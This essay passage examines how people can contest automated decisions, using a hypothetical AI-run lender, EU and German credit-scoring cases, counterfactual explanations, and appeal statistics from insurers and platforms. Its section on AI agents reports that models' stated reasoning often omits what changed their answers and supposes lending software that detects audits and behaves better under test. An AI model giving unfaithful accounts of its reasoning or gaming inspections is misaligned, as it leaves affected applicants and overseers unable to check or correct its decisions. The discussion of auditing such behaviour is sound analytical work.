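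The obvious reply is to send the appeal to someone the rule doesn't bind. Gelbach and Marcus distinguish errors, where an official misapplies an acceptable policy, from problems, which include bad policies. A tribunal inside the agency can catch the errors but has to uphold the policy. For example, the American Board of Immigration Appeals once decided that a person who had suffered genital mutilation had not shown a risk of future persecution, because the mutilation had already happened. Immigration judges who followed that reasoning were doing what the Board required. A federal appeals court, which could apply the asylum regulations directly, rejected it as a significant error.

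Patterns in appeals can also expose a bad rule. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration ended disability benefits for hundreds of thousands of people. The courts sent back 19% of appeals in 1980 and nearly 60% in 1984, and the faults in the agency's policies on mental impairments soon became obvious. Most bad rules do less damage and attract less attention. Gelbach and Marcus suggest that courts keep a grid with a row for each judge whose decisions are appealed and a column for each kind of objection, and record how often each objection succeeds. A judge who loses on every objection is probably at fault, but if every judge loses on the same one, the problem is probably the policy. They know of no court that does this.

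At an AI-run lender, the grid might have only one row, because copies of the same agent could handle every application. A court could then no longer compare judges. But an objection that succeeds against one refusal would very likely apply to thousands of others.

Pi and colleagues also found that disputes over AI that begin with one unfair decision typically expand to include the system's design and the organization's practices, but they selected well-known disputes, which may be the most likely to expand. The experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* were less hopeful about individual appeals. One said that people want to protect their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P." The experts expected more from class actions but thought the EU had done too little to explore them.

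All these replies need a higher norm that can override the rule. Discrimination law might provide one for the postcode penalty. It probably wouldn't for the threshold of 0.90, which is harsh but breaks no law, so the sceptics' argument holds there. How much that matters depends on how many bad rules are lawful. One could take a sample of unsuccessful appeals, count how often the reviewer replied that the organization had followed its policy, and check whether any outside body could have overruled the policy in those cases. If one nearly always could have, better courts would solve most of the problem.

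### Dependence that no decision reveals

Republican theorists who think only agents can dominate people would look for the fault in whoever wrote the rule. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) draws on more radical republicans, who think the fault may not lie in anyone's rule or decision.

The two sides disagree about cases like the philosopher Frank Lovett's imaginary island, where a few masters own many slaves until the masters repent and sail away. The former slaves may still be hungry, but Lovett holds that nobody dominates them any longer. Alex Gourevitch, one of the radicals, answers that a slave in ancient Rome had many masters besides the owner, because free Romans together maintained the institution of slavery. Workers today can leave a particular employer, but if one group owns everything people need in order to work, they still have to work for somebody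 in that group. Gourevitch says such workers assent to their contracts without consenting to them.

Hoeksema finds the same kind of dependence on digital platforms. A platform becomes more useful with every person who joins, so investors tolerate losses for years while it grows. By the time it has to make money, drivers need it for their wages and politicians need it to reach voters. During the pandemic, many EU governments also came to rely on infrastructure from Google and Apple for their contact-tracing apps. Users form habits, such as agreeing to terms they haven't read, until the arrangement seems natural. An appeal could not undo any of this, because no single decision caused it.

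The lender could become indispensable in the same way. Suppose shops start offering its credit at the till, landlords start asking tenants for its score, and the town's last bank closes its branch. Even if the lender treated every applicant fairly and the woman won every appeal, she could still have to keep on good terms with it for the rest of her life.

Hoeksema's main illustration is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. After the takeover, the company suspended several journalists, then reinstated them following public criticism and a poll of users. In another poll, 57.5% of more than 17 million votes were for Musk to step down as head of the company. He stepped down as chief executive some months later but kept the company. Users had got individual decisions reversed and seen the chief executive replaced, but the owner could still redesign the platform at will. This is ambiguous evidence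 for structural domination, because Musk is an identifiable owner with uncontrolled power, which Pettit's theory already covers. The structure mainly helps explain why people who objected to the new rules found it hard to leave.

One can also reply that the structure is built by decisions, which people can challenge. When Twitter temporarily blocked links to Mastodon, a rival service, people could object. A competition authority could likewise challenge the lender's exclusive deals with shops. But this reply works best for large, visible steps. When the first shop offers credit at the till, the woman has no reason to complain, because the credit is convenient.

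Hoeksema would keep the older theory and individual remedies but would give priority to structural reforms, and considers shared ownership of digital infrastructure. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes rights to evidence for people who contest algorithmic decisions, and likewise presents these rights as a complement to structural reform.

One could test whether structure matters separately by comparing towns whose lenders have equally good appeals procedures but where borrowers have more or fewer lenders to choose from. If borrowers in a town with one lender accept worse terms, or avoid complaining for fear of spoiling their record, then good appeals haven't removed the lender's power over them. If they behave like borrowers elsewhere, there is little sign that structure has a separate effect.

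### Protected but left out

Now suppose the town has several lenders and this one is unusually scrupulous. Before ending loans under 1,000 euros, its policy agents study what borrowers need, compare the alternatives and publish their reasons. An independent tribunal with the power to stop the change hears objections and finds the reasons sound. This use of power would be hard to call arbitrary, but the people of the town could take part in the decision only by objecting to it.

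In *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination* (2008), the political theorist Patchen Markell separates two questions that republicans tend to run together. Domination concerns control, and people escape it when those who hold power over them have to answer to them. Usurpation concerns involvement, and it happens when something people might have done themselves goes on without them, however well someone controls it. Markell asks, "to what extent is it happening through you, through your activity?" At the scrupulous lender, hardly any of it happens through the borrowers.

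Pettit agrees that editorial control is not enough, but mainly because editors can't make sure that anyone looks for good policies. Markell's complaint would remain even if the agents had already found the best policy, because it rests on the premise that taking part has value apart from the quality of the result.

It also assumes that the decision was partly theirs to make, which is the weakest part of the argument. Being affected by a decision doesn't give people a share of the authority to make it. When a bakery stops selling rye bread, its customers may be sorry, but the baker was never acting on their behalf. A private lender that stops offering small loans could say the same.

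A credit union belongs to its members, so if the same agents ended small loans there, they would be settling a question that was the members' to decide. A tribunal that approved the decision would not give it back to them. The lender's shareholders are in the same position. They may be pleased with the profits, but they had no more part in the decision than the garage owner did. Markell's argument, usually made on behalf of people without power, therefore applies more easily to the owners of an AI-run company than to its customers.

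The members of the credit union might also vote to leave lending policy to the agents because they would rather spend their time on other things. The agents don't seem to have usurped the members' authority as long as the members can reverse that vote and understand the policy well enough to know when they should. But if no member has read the policy for ten years, they may be unable to take back control in practice, even though the rules still allow it.

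This argument would apply even to a perfect appeals process, so the share of appeals that succeed can't test it. Tracing where an organization's policies come from would be more useful. If many of the lender's products began as suggestions in borrowers' complaints, contesting decisions already involves people in making them, and the gap between control and involvement is small in practice. If the complaints only ever removed options that the agents had proposed, Markell would be right about the lender. Evidence can't settle whether involvement matters in itself, but if people with strong rights of appeal still asked for a vote, that would be some reason to think it does.

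### Trust that appeals haven't earned

An appeals process could also do harm by making people trust a system that nobody has examined. In a large 1978 study of disability hearings, Mashaw and several colleagues listed greater public confidence in the outcomes as a possible benefit of court review. But the courts review few of the decisions that gain this confidence. Gelbach and Marcus put the share at about 3% for social security judges and about 0.03% for the office that hears disputes over Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

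Organizations have an incentive to encourage such confidence. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board of Veterans' Appeals used its quality program to placate Congress and other overseers with "the appearance of accuracy". The program was an internal check, not an appeal, but an appeals office can serve the same purpose. *Beyond Explanation* takes seriously several scholars' warnings that formal accountability mechanisms can become rituals.

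An AI-run lender would be well equipped to handle appeals without changing how it lends. Its complaints agent could answer within seconds, apologize, give reasons and correct every wrong income figure. Because customers would report that they were satisfied, the regulator would send its few inspectors to a lender with less satisfied customers, and the postcode penalty would remain in place.

Appeals can, however, leave a public record that critics can use. Mashaw's group also credited court decisions with revealing agency work that is otherwise largely invisible. In *Padro v. Astrue*, a class action brought in New York, claimants alleged that some judges in the Queens hearing office systematically denied people a fair process, and supported this with quotations from dozens of public court opinions in individual cases. The lender's replies go only to the applicants, so its appeals would provide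 reassurance but no public record unless a law required it to publish them.

Researchers could measure the reassurance in an experiment by describing the same lender to two groups of people and telling only one group that the lender has an appeals process, which has never reversed a decision. If that group trusted the lender more, the mere existence of the process would account for the added trust. Researchers could also check whether regulators inspect organizations less often once those organizations have an appeals office. If published appeals instead led to more inspections, the worry would be largely misplaced.

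## Whether affected people can find out and prove that a decision is wrong

An appeals process can only correct a mistake that somebody has noticed and can prove. The woman with the payslip can prove her case with that one document once she learns which income figure the lender used. Other applicants may suspect a mistake without knowing what to look for. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good explanation would be enough for these applicants, or whether they also need evidence they can check themselves.

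### An explanation that didn't fit the decision

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the agency gave her an explanation that couldn't account for the refusal. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

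Getting a better explanation took years. The data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, and a court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already disclosed enough, although it had added nothing. Another court then asked an expert what information the woman would need. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check that these were true, she would also need a list of scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

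The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An agency can't meet this demand by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise or easy to understand. It also can't argue that its system is too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency in this case had calculated two conflicting results, it had to explain the difference.

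Organizations may still keep some trade secrets, but they no longer decide alone which ones. They have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests case by case. Suppose the lender says its table of points is secret. A judge could read the table and tell the woman only that her income and postcode lowered her score. The judge might catch a dishonest explanation this way, but wouldn't know that she earns 2,400 euros. To find an error in her recorded income, she would use her separate right to see the data the lender holds about her.

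Austria's highest administrative court has confirmed that an applicant gets the explanation only if the decision counts as automated under Article 22 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). An applicant usually can't see whether a credit score influenced another company's decision strongly enough for it to count, and at least one German court has put the burden of proof on the applicant. People may therefore need evidence of how a decision was made before they can ask for an explanation of it.

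German courts also disagree about how much a credit agency must reveal. LG Bayreuth, in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), held that an agency must explain which data affected a score and with what weight, and that trade secrecy does not exempt it. In November 2025, a court in Wiesbaden reached a similar result for a consumer whom SCHUFA had scored at 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Other courts have accepted the agencies' claims of secrecy.

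SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler score built from twelve criteria, which it says people can calculate themselves from their own data. Complaints to German consumer advice centres suggest this doesn't settle many disputes. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of those centres, describes a man with more than 300,000 euros in savings and no debts who felt harmed by his score of 695. Another person learned that moving house can lower a score and asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A third wanted to correct the date they had moved in, and SCHUFA asked for a certificate that costs money. The federation selected striking cases, so they can't show how common such problems are.

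Many of these people were objecting to the criteria. A published formula lets them check the arithmetic, but to check whether people who have just moved pay their bills less reliably, they would need repayment figures for other customers.

### What a counterfactual explanation can reveal

A counterfactual explanation shows a person how different data would have changed the result. A program usually produces it by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that reverses the decision. The search takes little computation, most people can understand the explanation, and the organization doesn't have to reveal its model.

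The lender's records show that the woman earns 1,400 euros a month, but she earns 2,400. If the lender writes, "With 600 euros more income a month, you would have been accepted", it means an income of 2,000 euros, but she will think it requires 3,000 and may accept the refusal. The lender could describe the model just as correctly by writing "With an income of 2,000 euros a month", and she would spot the mistake at once.

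*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* examines when counterfactual explanations help. Its standard is that an applicant needs enough information to trigger a review by showing a serious possibility of error, not enough to overturn the decision. The paper then applies counterfactuals to several kinds of mistake.

Some decisions are wrong because they rely on wrong data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led the bank to approve her, exposes the error only if it mentions that ratio, and nothing ensures that it will. The bank could find the error much more easily by showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is correct.

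Discrimination is harder to detect. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives a rejected applicant strong grounds for a review. But programs that suggest useful changes look for things people can alter, such as their savings, so they leave out race. Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so an employer can pick one that doesn't reveal discrimination. Detection is even harder when the discrimination depends on a combination of characteristics. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might not change the decision, while changing both would. With five such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to check.

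A model that is accurate in general can also be wrong about someone unusual. In the paper's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" shows him which pattern the model relied on, but he can explain why it doesn't apply to him only if he knows a fair amount about iron and anaemia.

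### Why a near miss proves little

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would oblige a lender to reverse its decision, rather than just review it. They prove that a counterfactual explanation does not normally create that obligation.

A lending decision is epistemically correct if it applies the lender's threshold to an accurate estimate of the applicant's risk. A decision that differs from the correct one is "epistemically contestable". "Somewhere contestable" is a weaker condition, which requires only that the two decisions would differ for some set of data close to the applicant's.

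A lender refuses an applicant whose income really is 1,990 euros and tells her that it would have approved her with 2,000. She argues that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, the lender is wrong either to refuse her or to be willing to approve someone with 2,000 euros, but she can't show that the mistake was refusing her. The lender could restore consistency by refusing them both.

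Her premise may also be false. A lender can approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old is old enough to sign the contract.

Other common explanation methods have the same weakness. LIME, for example, estimates whether each piece of data raises or lowers the score for people similar to the applicant. If it finds that a higher income lowers her score, the model probably scores people like her incorrectly. But the error may be too small to change any decision, including hers.

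### Evidence that could reverse a decision

A decision is easiest to prove wrong when it rests on wrong data. If a woman who was refused a loan proves that she earns 2,400 euros, and the lender's model approves her at that income, the lender can defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is wrong. To prove her case, she needs to see the data the lender used and run the model again with her correct income.

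Disagreement between equally good models is another kind of evidence. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. Either the 60 or the 40 must be wrong, so a model drawn at random from this process has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares, provided that her data are correct.

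This is a good reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to approve the loan, since most of the models refused her. Even if all 100 models had agreed, the decision could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same records.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to submit facts that the model ignores, such as a signed contract for a better job. They argue that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the lender's predictions are as good as the evidence allows. But it can increase that number at the lender's threshold of 0.90, if every mistake counts equally. Suppose 92% of a group would repay and the lender approves them all, so 8% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 98% and 86%. The lender now refuses the second half, most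 of whom would have repaid, and 44% of its decisions across the whole group are wrong.

The evidence can still be useful to the lender, because a high threshold implies that a default costs it much more than a lost customer. It is also useful to an applicant with good news to report. But the lender has no model of how much a job contract matters, so the applicant would have to persuade it.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence. They concede that training extra models, opening them to queries and answering every submission could be expensive, but say that an organization that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. Their argument works best when the lender wants to find good borrowers. They leave open who should provide the evidence when the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's.

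### What 168 legal cases show

If explanations are rarely enough, people who obtain evidence should do better than people who don't. In *Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart looks for this pattern in 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, over decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, housing and criminal justice. Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| Failure | How it would look at the lender | Remedy |
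|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The refusal gives no reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter blames her income, but she can't check the figure | Access to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | She has a payslip and nowhere to send it | A compulsory route of appeal |
| A forum without standards | The reviewer can decide on any grounds | Published standards and precedents |
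| Standards without a remedy | The reviewer agrees with her, but the refusal stands | A duty to put things right |

Among resolved cases, people won 101 of the 109 in which they had some access to evidence and 1 of the 11 in which they had none.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Success in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
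| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation made no visible difference to whether people won. People who had evidence won 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. People lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence. The only win without evidence came in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

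Stewart doesn't claim that evidence caused the wins, because the cases are far from a random sample. Lawyers turn down clients whose claims they can't prove. People may drop a case if the evidence reveals no wrongdoing, and defendants may settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong.

Stewart's method of collecting cases adds to the problem. The study took consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above 50,000 dollars from regulators' published enforcement actions. It counts these outcomes as successes, and regulators can usually obtain evidence, so many of the successful cases with evidence were included because they succeeded. The study also counted borderline cases as having partial access if the people suing could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases are more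 likely to be able to do.

Stewart also coded every case alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of them and gave the same answer about access in 47, which shows that Stewart was consistent but not that anyone else would agree. The group without evidence has only 11 resolved cases, so coding a few cases differently would matter. One table in the paper puts 13 cases in that group instead. A dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates appears in the text as a loss despite evidence, but in the list of cases as a loss without evidence.

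All six losses with full access were cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post, and concludes that a challenger must first obtain evidence and then find a law that recognizes the claim. These cases illustrate that conclusion poorly. A court dismissed *Force v. Facebook* before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so "full access" overstates what they had, and the Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* under anti-terrorism law, not Section 230.

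To win a challenge, people need both evidence and a rule that the decision breaks, whatever the case numbers show. The woman's neighbours could prove exactly how many points the system deducts for their postcode and still lose their case if no law or declared norm forbids the penalty. The case numbers can't establish how much access to evidence would help people who now lack it. The better argument for access is that, without it, a court never finds out whether their complaint was justified.

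### A right to question the system

*Beyond Explanation* proposes a right that Stewart calls counterfactual interrogation. After an unfavorable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test copy of the system. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the score and ranking for each, without seeing the model itself. The organization would have to use the version of the system that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, any doubt would be resolved in the person's favor.

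Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference before an independent adjudicator, though this doesn't win her the job.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues' argument, a changed result alone shows only that there may be an error nearby. Maria's test is stronger because she can add that her age shouldn't matter. At the lender, the woman could enter 2,400 euros, see an approval and have nearly all the proof she needs. A neighbour who discovered the postcode penalty this way would still have to persuade the adjudicator that it is unfair.

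*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also recommends letting people choose their own queries, with help from case workers. Applicants know their own lives but often can't tell which facts matter, and an experienced case worker would know what to ask them.

Applicants might use such access to game the system. Stewart answers that 50 queries are far too few to map a model with dozens of inputs. But 200 applicants who pooled their queries would have 10,000. Stewart would flag groups that submit identical tests, but this would also flag neighbours investigating a postcode penalty together. Another suggested limit is 10 queries a month across all of a person's applications, so using all 50 would take five months. The August paper adds that queries can leak private information. Limits reduce that risk, but they also make people less likely to find the error.

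Organizations could cheat too. A lender's software might detect a test and behave better than it does with real applicants, as some carmakers' software did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes surprise inspections, logs that show whether the system treats tests differently, and penalties.

The cost depends mostly on how much help people need. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records, and Stewart estimates that each costs 5 to 10 dollars to handle, or 40 to 80 million dollars a year in total. Case workers would cost far more per person helped. Stewart accepts that professionals may end up doing most of the testing, as they do when civil rights groups test landlords for discrimination.

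### Reasons written by AI agents

These proposals mostly concern a single model that turns an application into a score. At an AI-run lender, one agent might look up the woman's income, another read her bank statements, a third apply the policy and a fourth write the refusal letter. Extending the proposals to such a lender takes some guesswork.

The agent that writes the letter may not have the other agents' reasons for refusing her. If the file shows a refusal and a low income, it can write a sensible paragraph connecting them, even if income wasn't the reason. Similarly, the agency sent the Austrian woman a different score from the one that led to her refusal. A fluent letter would make this kind of mismatch harder to notice.

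Asking the agent that made the decision doesn't solve this, because a language model's account of its reasoning can leave out what affected its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But an auditor could test the lender's agent the same way, by changing an applicant's postcode and checking whether the decision changes and, if so, whether the postcode appears in the stated reasons.

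Agents are also harder to test than a scoring model. They may decide differently on a second attempt, or rely on notes and web pages that have since changed. To rerun a decision under the same conditions, the lender would have to save everything the agents read and the version of each model. It would also have to prevent the agents from acting on the test result, such as by reporting another refusal to a credit agency. If the lender ran the woman's application 100 times and the agents approved it 40 times, she could make the same argument as an applicant about whom 100 models disagree.

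The most trustworthy record would come from software that the agents can't edit and that logs the documents they open, the messages they exchange and the decisions they make. Such a log would show the figure of 1,400 euros, but not whether the postcode affected the decision, because the agents would have read the postcode along with everything else in the file.

Written reasons could still be useful as commitments, even if nobody can be sure they describe what happened. American courts generally uphold a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Under a similar rule, a lender that cited the woman's income in its letter couldn't invent another reason once she proved the figure wrong. Its agents might then write vaguer letters or list every possible reason, so the rule would have to require specific reasons. Her neighbours would still need to run tests, because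 a lender can't be held to a reason it never wrote down.

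## Who appeals, who wins and who hears the appeal

The woman can now prove that she earns 2,400 euros a month, but she won't get the loan until she appeals and someone with authority reads her payslip. Many people with a good case never appeal, and some who do will find that the reviewer just trusts the software. The best figures on this come from American health insurers and from online platforms in the EU. People run all these companies, but software makes or prepares many of their decisions.

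### Treatment that insurers refuse

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the American government pays to cover mainly older people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before some expensive treatments, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy organization KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, wholly or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals and won at least part of what they wanted in 80.7% of the appeals.

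Insurers therefore overturned about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total, and nobody challenged 3.6 million. The share of refusals that people appeal has grown from 7.5% in 2019, but it varies widely between companies. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals, and members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Centene refused an unusually large share of requests, then overturned 95.5% of the refusals that were appealed.

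KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports newer but narrower figures. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so they don't show that insurers became stricter after 2024. The reporting rules also don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

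### Why a high reversal rate is ambiguous

Suppose two lenders publish the same figures for a month in which each refused 1,000 people, 100 of them appealed and 80 won. The first lender made only those 80 mistakes, so its appeals process has corrected all of them. The second lender also wrongly refused 720 of the 900 people who didn't appeal, so nine out of ten of its mistakes still stand.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. A doctor may have left out a document and supplied it with the appeal, in which case the insurer was right to refuse the claim based on the information it had.

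To tell the two lenders apart, someone has to check refusals that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did something close to this in a 2022 report on a random sample of 250 refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2019. Of the refused requests, 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests, and appeals can't have corrected more than 380,000 of them. At least 150,000 people would have gone without treatment they were entitled to, or waited for it. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and old. But 13% is far below 81%, so people who appeal seem either to have much better cases than people who don't or to add better evidence when they appeal.

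Even without a sample, reversals can establish a minimum number of mistakes (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026, *Accounting for Trust and Safety*). If a platform reverses *R* decisions, and a share ε of those reversals were not real admissions of error, it made at least (1 − ε)*R* mistakes, regardless of who chose to appeal. Reversals prompted by new evidence or goodwill count towards ε.

Suppose the lender promises that no more than 2% of its refusals will be wrong. It refuses 10,000 people, which allows it 200 mistakes, and then reverses 300 refusals on appeal. Even if a quarter of those reversals were goodwill gestures to people it had correctly refused, it made at least 225 mistakes and broke its promise. If it had reversed only 100, that wouldn't show it had kept the promise, because any number of the people who didn't appeal might have been wrongly refused.

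Agarwal and colleagues work for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and their paper is purely theoretical. They point out that the check needs a target announced in advance, which EU law doesn't require platforms to set. It also measures mistakes against the organization's own policy, so the postcode penalty would never count as one, however many people it harmed.

### Posts and accounts that platforms remove

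The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform when it removes their post or suspends their account, and also when it leaves up a post they have reported. If the platform rejects the complaint, they can go to a certified dispute body outside the company. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them.

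Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures in very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of complaints, YouTube in 10% and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 94%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose their outcomes.

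The share of decisions that people appeal is harder to estimate. TikTok reported about 15.4 million complaints in those six months and sent 169 million explanations of moderation decisions to a public EU database. That would be about one complaint for every eleven decisions, but the ratio is only a rough guide because some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up and the data are poor. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms studied.

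Hardly anyone goes on to take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Users won 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

The records of one of these bodies suggest that default rulings are another explanation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the defaults as wins would raise that figure to 88%, although the centre never saw the content in most of those cases.

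| Who decided | Period | Decisions on appeals | Share in favour of the person appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage insurers | 2024 | About 470,000 | 81%, wholly or partly |
| Very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, wholly or partly |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, without seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 | 100%, by default |

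Defaults are most common when people have the most to lose. More than 5,000 of the disputes the centre accepted were about account suspensions, which can cut someone off from their friends or income. The centre received the content it needed in fewer than 150 of these disputes, and overturned the suspension in about a third of those.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy, because platforms don't have to follow the outside bodies' rulings. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, give figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Fewer than 7% of people who brought a dispute about a Meta platform got what they asked for.

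### People who don't appeal

Not appealing is often sensible. Someone whose joke Facebook removes has little reason to spend an evening getting it back. Low appeal rates are more worrying when people needed what they were refused and had a good case, as many Medicare patients probably did.

Some people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured American adults were unsure whether they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, or thought they had none. Others know but don't expect an appeal to help. Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users also included 245 who chose not to appeal. According to Lyons and colleagues, some of them didn't know how, and others thought the platform wouldn't answer. Lyons and colleagues also list cost, time and not knowing one's rights as barriers to taking an agency to court,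 and note that algorithmic decisions can affect vulnerable communities the most.

Even people who know their rights may need help. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest a decision depended on others, such as the officials who dealt with them and third parties who could support them. This suggests that a well-designed form will not be enough. A woman who is nervous about official letters might ask a clerk at an ordinary bank what "insufficient affordability" means. At the AI-run lender she could ask the complaints agent, which might explain it more patiently than the clerk but also works for the organization she wants to challenge.

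Organized help seems to bring in more cases. Appeals Centre Europe received its highest monthly number of disputes in March 2026 and attributes this to strong engagement from user groups. Organizations can also send cases to further review automatically. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to appeal again. The patient still has to make the first appeal, which is where most people drop out.

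Delay also discourages people from appealing. The average dispute at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days. A woman who needs a loan to repair her car by Monday would gain nothing from winning an appeal two months later, and might borrow from a worse lender in the meantime.

Some obstacles are in the complaint system itself. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the company has four months to make it simpler to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes the aim as an easily accessible complaints system. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, counts unjustified account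 suspensions among the problems that remain unsolved.

People may also lose the right to complain if they misuse it. The Digital Services Act lets platforms stop handling complaints from users who frequently make obviously unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions on this ground in half a year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Many may have been justified, since spammers can file complaints too. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, and an AI-run lender with the same power could ignore complaints from its most persistent critics.

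### How people judge an appeals process

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested whether people consider an unfavourable moderation decision fairer when they can appeal it. In a large online experiment, participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was and how much control they felt. None of the several forms of appeal tested improved these ratings compared with having no appeal.

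Participants' written appeals help explain this. Besides disputing the decision, participants objected to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal could only get a post restored, so it could not address those objections.

*What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Henrietta Lyons and three co-authors, reports a study in which participants chose repeatedly between imaginary review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, whether the affected person could take part, and how long the review took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick answer, and in a separate survey they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included being properly understood and treated with dignity, but also the belief that such a review gave them the best chance of winning. People may therefore prefer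 human reviewers partly because they expect better results, and this preference could change if AI reviewers turned out to decide in their favor more often.

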